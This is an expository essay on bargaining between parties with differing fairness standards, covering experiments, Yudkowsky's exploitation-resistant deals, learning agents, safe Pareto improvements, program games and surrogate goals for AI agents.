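Ordinary ideas of fairness imply different splits when the disagreement payoffs are unequal. In 2013, Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich published an experiment in which both players knew how much money they were dividing and what each would get if they failed to agree. These disagreement payoffs varied from round to round. If people are neutral about risk, raising one player's disagreement payoff by a dollar should give that player 50 cents more of the money being divided. Participants responded in the predicted direction, but by much less. This happened both when the two players each made a single demand at the same time and when they could bargain freely, and also when the amount to be divided was four times as large.

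Anbarci and Feltovich showed that risk aversion can't explain the weak response, but a simple model of people who care about each other's payoffs can. Such people give a stronger party more than half, but less than its strength would let it demand.

The same concern appears when one person makes a single offer and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Croson's *Information in Ultimatum Games* summarises research showing that people offer more than a purely selfish player would, and that others reject small offers even though they would otherwise get nothing. But fairness can influence a bargain only if the parties know how much they are dividing. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* describes an experiment in which outcomes became more unequal when one side didn't know the total, and more unequal still when neither side did.

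These results give some support to Oesterheld's claim. Most pairs reach a deal, and people moderate the effects of unequal strength without being told to. But these people can talk, use the same money, and grew up with similar customs, and a noticeable share of their bargains still fail when two reasonable standards conflict. Agents who can't communicate can't give way at the last minute, so such conflicts would probably hurt them more often.

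### When both sides are sincere

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked for a way to deal with people who honestly disagree about fairness without rewarding those who only pretend to. In his example, two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each can read the other's source code, so they can make binding agreements. They get 12 each if they cooperate in every round and 8 each if they never do.

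Suppose the first agent thinks that 12 each is fair, and the second proposes a deal worth 9 to the first and 14 to itself. The first should refuse, even though it would get only 8 without a deal. If it would accept 9, anyone who can read its code will offer it 9.

Suppose the second agent sincerely thinks that 11 for the first and 13 for itself is fair. If the first agent accepts that split, it still gives others a reason to adopt skewed ideas of fairness. But the first agent can safely accept a deal worth 10 to itself and 11 to the second. The second agent then gets less than the 12 it would have had if it had shared the first agent's standard, so it gains nothing from the disagreement. The second agent can safely accept too, because it thinks the first deserved 11, and the first gets only 10. Both get more than the 8 they would each have with no deal.

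More generally, each side can prepare a series of deals that starts with the one it thinks fair and gets worse for both sides. For example, Ana and Ben can earn $20 each alone or $100 together. Ana thinks $50 each is fair. For every $5 she gives up from her $50, she might insist that Ben give up at least $1 from his. Ben sincerely thinks he should get $60 and Ana $40, so for every $5 he gives up from his $60, he might insist that Ana give up at least $1 from her $40.

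The best deal that both accept is then worth $37.50 to Ana and $47.50 to Ben. They could carry it out by agreeing to a three-in-four chance of working together, with Ana getting $43.33 of the $100 and Ben $56.67, and a one-in-four chance of working alone. Their disagreement costs them $15 on average, compared with $60 if they made no deal. If Ben exaggerated and claimed $70 instead of $60, he would get only $45 and Ana $25.

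In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each side what the other thinks it deserves. Ana would then get $40 and Ben $50, which is better for both. But Ben would get $50 whatever he claimed for himself, so if he slightly disliked Ana, he could reduce her share without losing anything. One commenter therefore thought that agents need some penalty for disagreement unless they trust each other's reasoning. A larger penalty protects better against agents who misstate what they think is fair, but it also means that agents who honestly disagree lose more.

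Yudkowsky's method assumes that each agent already has some way of finding a fair deal, so it doesn't determine what is fair. The agent must also take account of what the other side can do elsewhere. For example, a shop that sells half the usual amount at an unfairly low price doesn't punish the buyer if the shop next door will sell the other half on the same terms. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalised Yudkowsky's method by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

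These calculations also assume that each side knows what a deal is worth to the other. If they don't, each has a reason to misreport its own value. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation and can't be sure a sale is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can bring about every worthwhile sale. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Even under the best procedure, the two trade only when the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does, and they lose about 16 percent of the possible gains. People may also misreport their values when it doesn't help them. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports an experiment in which participants persistently shaded their bids and chose strategies that were worse than an available alternative.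 Distant agents who never exchange reports can't lie to each other this way, but they have to guess each other's values.

### Learning agents with different standards

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied conflicting standards in software agents that learn by trial and error. In its simplest game, two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky concerts, and get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2.

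An agent that wants the largest total should choose Bach, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. An agent that wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible should choose Stravinsky. Under Nash's rule, the players should flip a coin that both can see, because the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a larger product than the payoffs from either concert. All three standards are impartial, so players who follow different ones can end up at different concerts even if neither is selfish.

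Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them up. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated with partners they had never met. In games like the one with the two concerts, agents that had learned the same standard did slightly worse with new partners than with their training partners, and agents that had learned different standards did much worse. In one game, some agents treated a partner's attempt to follow a different impartial standard as cheating and punished it.

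Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable standards. An agent that noticed its partner using a different standard picked again at random from its own set, and it punished only behaviour that fitted no acceptable standard. Coordination now failed only when the partners' sets had no standard in common. But a flexible agent can be exploited. If it accepts either the largest total or a more equal split, it will end up with the more equal split whenever its partner accepts nothing else. This gives partners a reason to be stubborn, and two stubborn agents may again fail to agree.

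These agents were simple programs that knew each other's payoffs, so their behavior is weak evidence of how today's AI agents would bargain. But the difficulty remains. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, which cites this work, makes the broader point that strategies from different equilibria typically don't cooperate with each other. Some researchers have since tried to limit the damage without getting the parties to agree on a standard of fairness.

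### Making disagreement less costly

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, which benefits all parties however they would have bargained. In the paper's example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. If both send troops to seize it, they fight a war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

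Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts and can't predict what it will do. But the parliaments can change the commissions' instructions. They tell the commissions to send only a political leader, and no troops, if they choose to claim the desert, and to treat two competing claims as if they were as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, since a country without an army would otherwise be open to invasion.

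The commissions now face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should decide in the same way. If Bobbesia's commission would have been the only one to send troops, it will now be the only one to send a leader, and Bobbesia still gets the desert. The outcome changes only when both commissions make a claim, which now leads to a harmless standoff worth 1 to each country instead of a war worth −3 to each. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission makes a claim a quarter of the time, so each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 under the old instructions to 1 under the new ones. The parliaments benefit even if they don't know how likely a claim is.

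Later work also allows the parties to make payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a game of chicken in which the second player can also concede. If the second player concedes, the first gets 8 and the second gets nothing, whether the first dares or swerves. Conceding produces the largest total, but it normally goes unused because the second player would always rather swerve.

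The players can agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, reveal their words, and then carry out a plan that depends on both. For instance, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3. If both write "dare", a lottery gives a five in twelve chance that they collide, and otherwise both swerve.

| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs when they use the papers |
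|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

With the papers, every payoff is halfway between the original one and 5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and no outcome is worse for either of them. This makes the papers easier to agree on than an ordinary compromise, such as flipping a coin to decide who dares. Each player could expect 3 from the coin flip, but a player who is confident of winning expects 5 without it and would refuse. Sometimes both players are confident. Both could still accept the papers, since a winner gets 5 with or without them.

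The papers still don't settle who should win, and the players may disagree about the best way to use them. In another version, the first player's payoffs could stay as they were in the original game while each of the second player's rises by 2. This would also be a safe Pareto improvement, but only the second player would benefit. The players would again have to bargain over the gains, though with less to lose than in the original game.

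*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) partly solves this problem for programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between two people. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, and these values are reversed for the second slot. A third is worth 1 to each. If both assistants insist on their own person's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both people get nothing.

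The assistants can use programs that renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the result would be wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, they carry that out instead. Here they could agree to replace a clash with the third slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about what players expect of each other, each should be willing to accept at least this much. One assumption is that players don't expect others to punish them merely for being willing to renegotiate.

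A player can rely on getting at least the lowest payoff it would get in any Pareto optimal outcome, which is 1 for each person in this example. Accepting that amount is no worse for the player than giving in completely, so it has no reason to hold out. But Ana and Ben can divide their $100 in any way, and the worst division Ana would accept leaves her with $20, the same as no deal, so this kind of renegotiation would guarantee her nothing extra. Renegotiation would help her much more if a failed negotiation led to a costly fight.

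A similar trick can work against threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post. Suppose Bob fears that Alice will threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her some of his resources. He could make himself care just as much about preventing something harmless, such as the production of a certain worthless coin. If Alice can make the coins using slightly fewer resources than mistreating animals would take, she will threaten to make them instead. Bob is as likely to give in as before, so Alice loses nothing, but no animals suffer if she carries out the threat.

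Parties may demand more if failure would harm them less, just as a driver with good insurance may take more risks. The commissions in the desert example don't have this incentive because they are instructed to treat a standoff as war. But the parliaments know that a standoff isn't war, so they might choose more aggressive commissions. As *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* explains, other parties will therefore join only if taking part doesn't encourage higher demands, and researchers haven't settled exactly what that condition should require.

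The agreements also depend on commitments that both sides can trust. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that the parties can verify afterwards. They also consider contracts in which the players sell an outside investor a security whose payout depends on what the players write on their papers. With such contracts, some safe Pareto improvement exists in nearly every game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed. In tests on randomly generated games, the new methods found improvements more often than earlier ones, and the improvements were larger, especially when players could pay each other.

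Distant agents can't sign contracts, so most of this work applies to parties who can interact. Its most likely users are AI systems that can show each other their code. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes the centre's February 2026 workshop on how AI companies could make such agreements more likely. Participants stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests of whether current models behave in plainly harmful ways. Developers could also rule out a useful agreement by accident. For example, a strict ban on an AI changing its own goals could stop it from adopting a harmless surrogate goal when someone threatens it.
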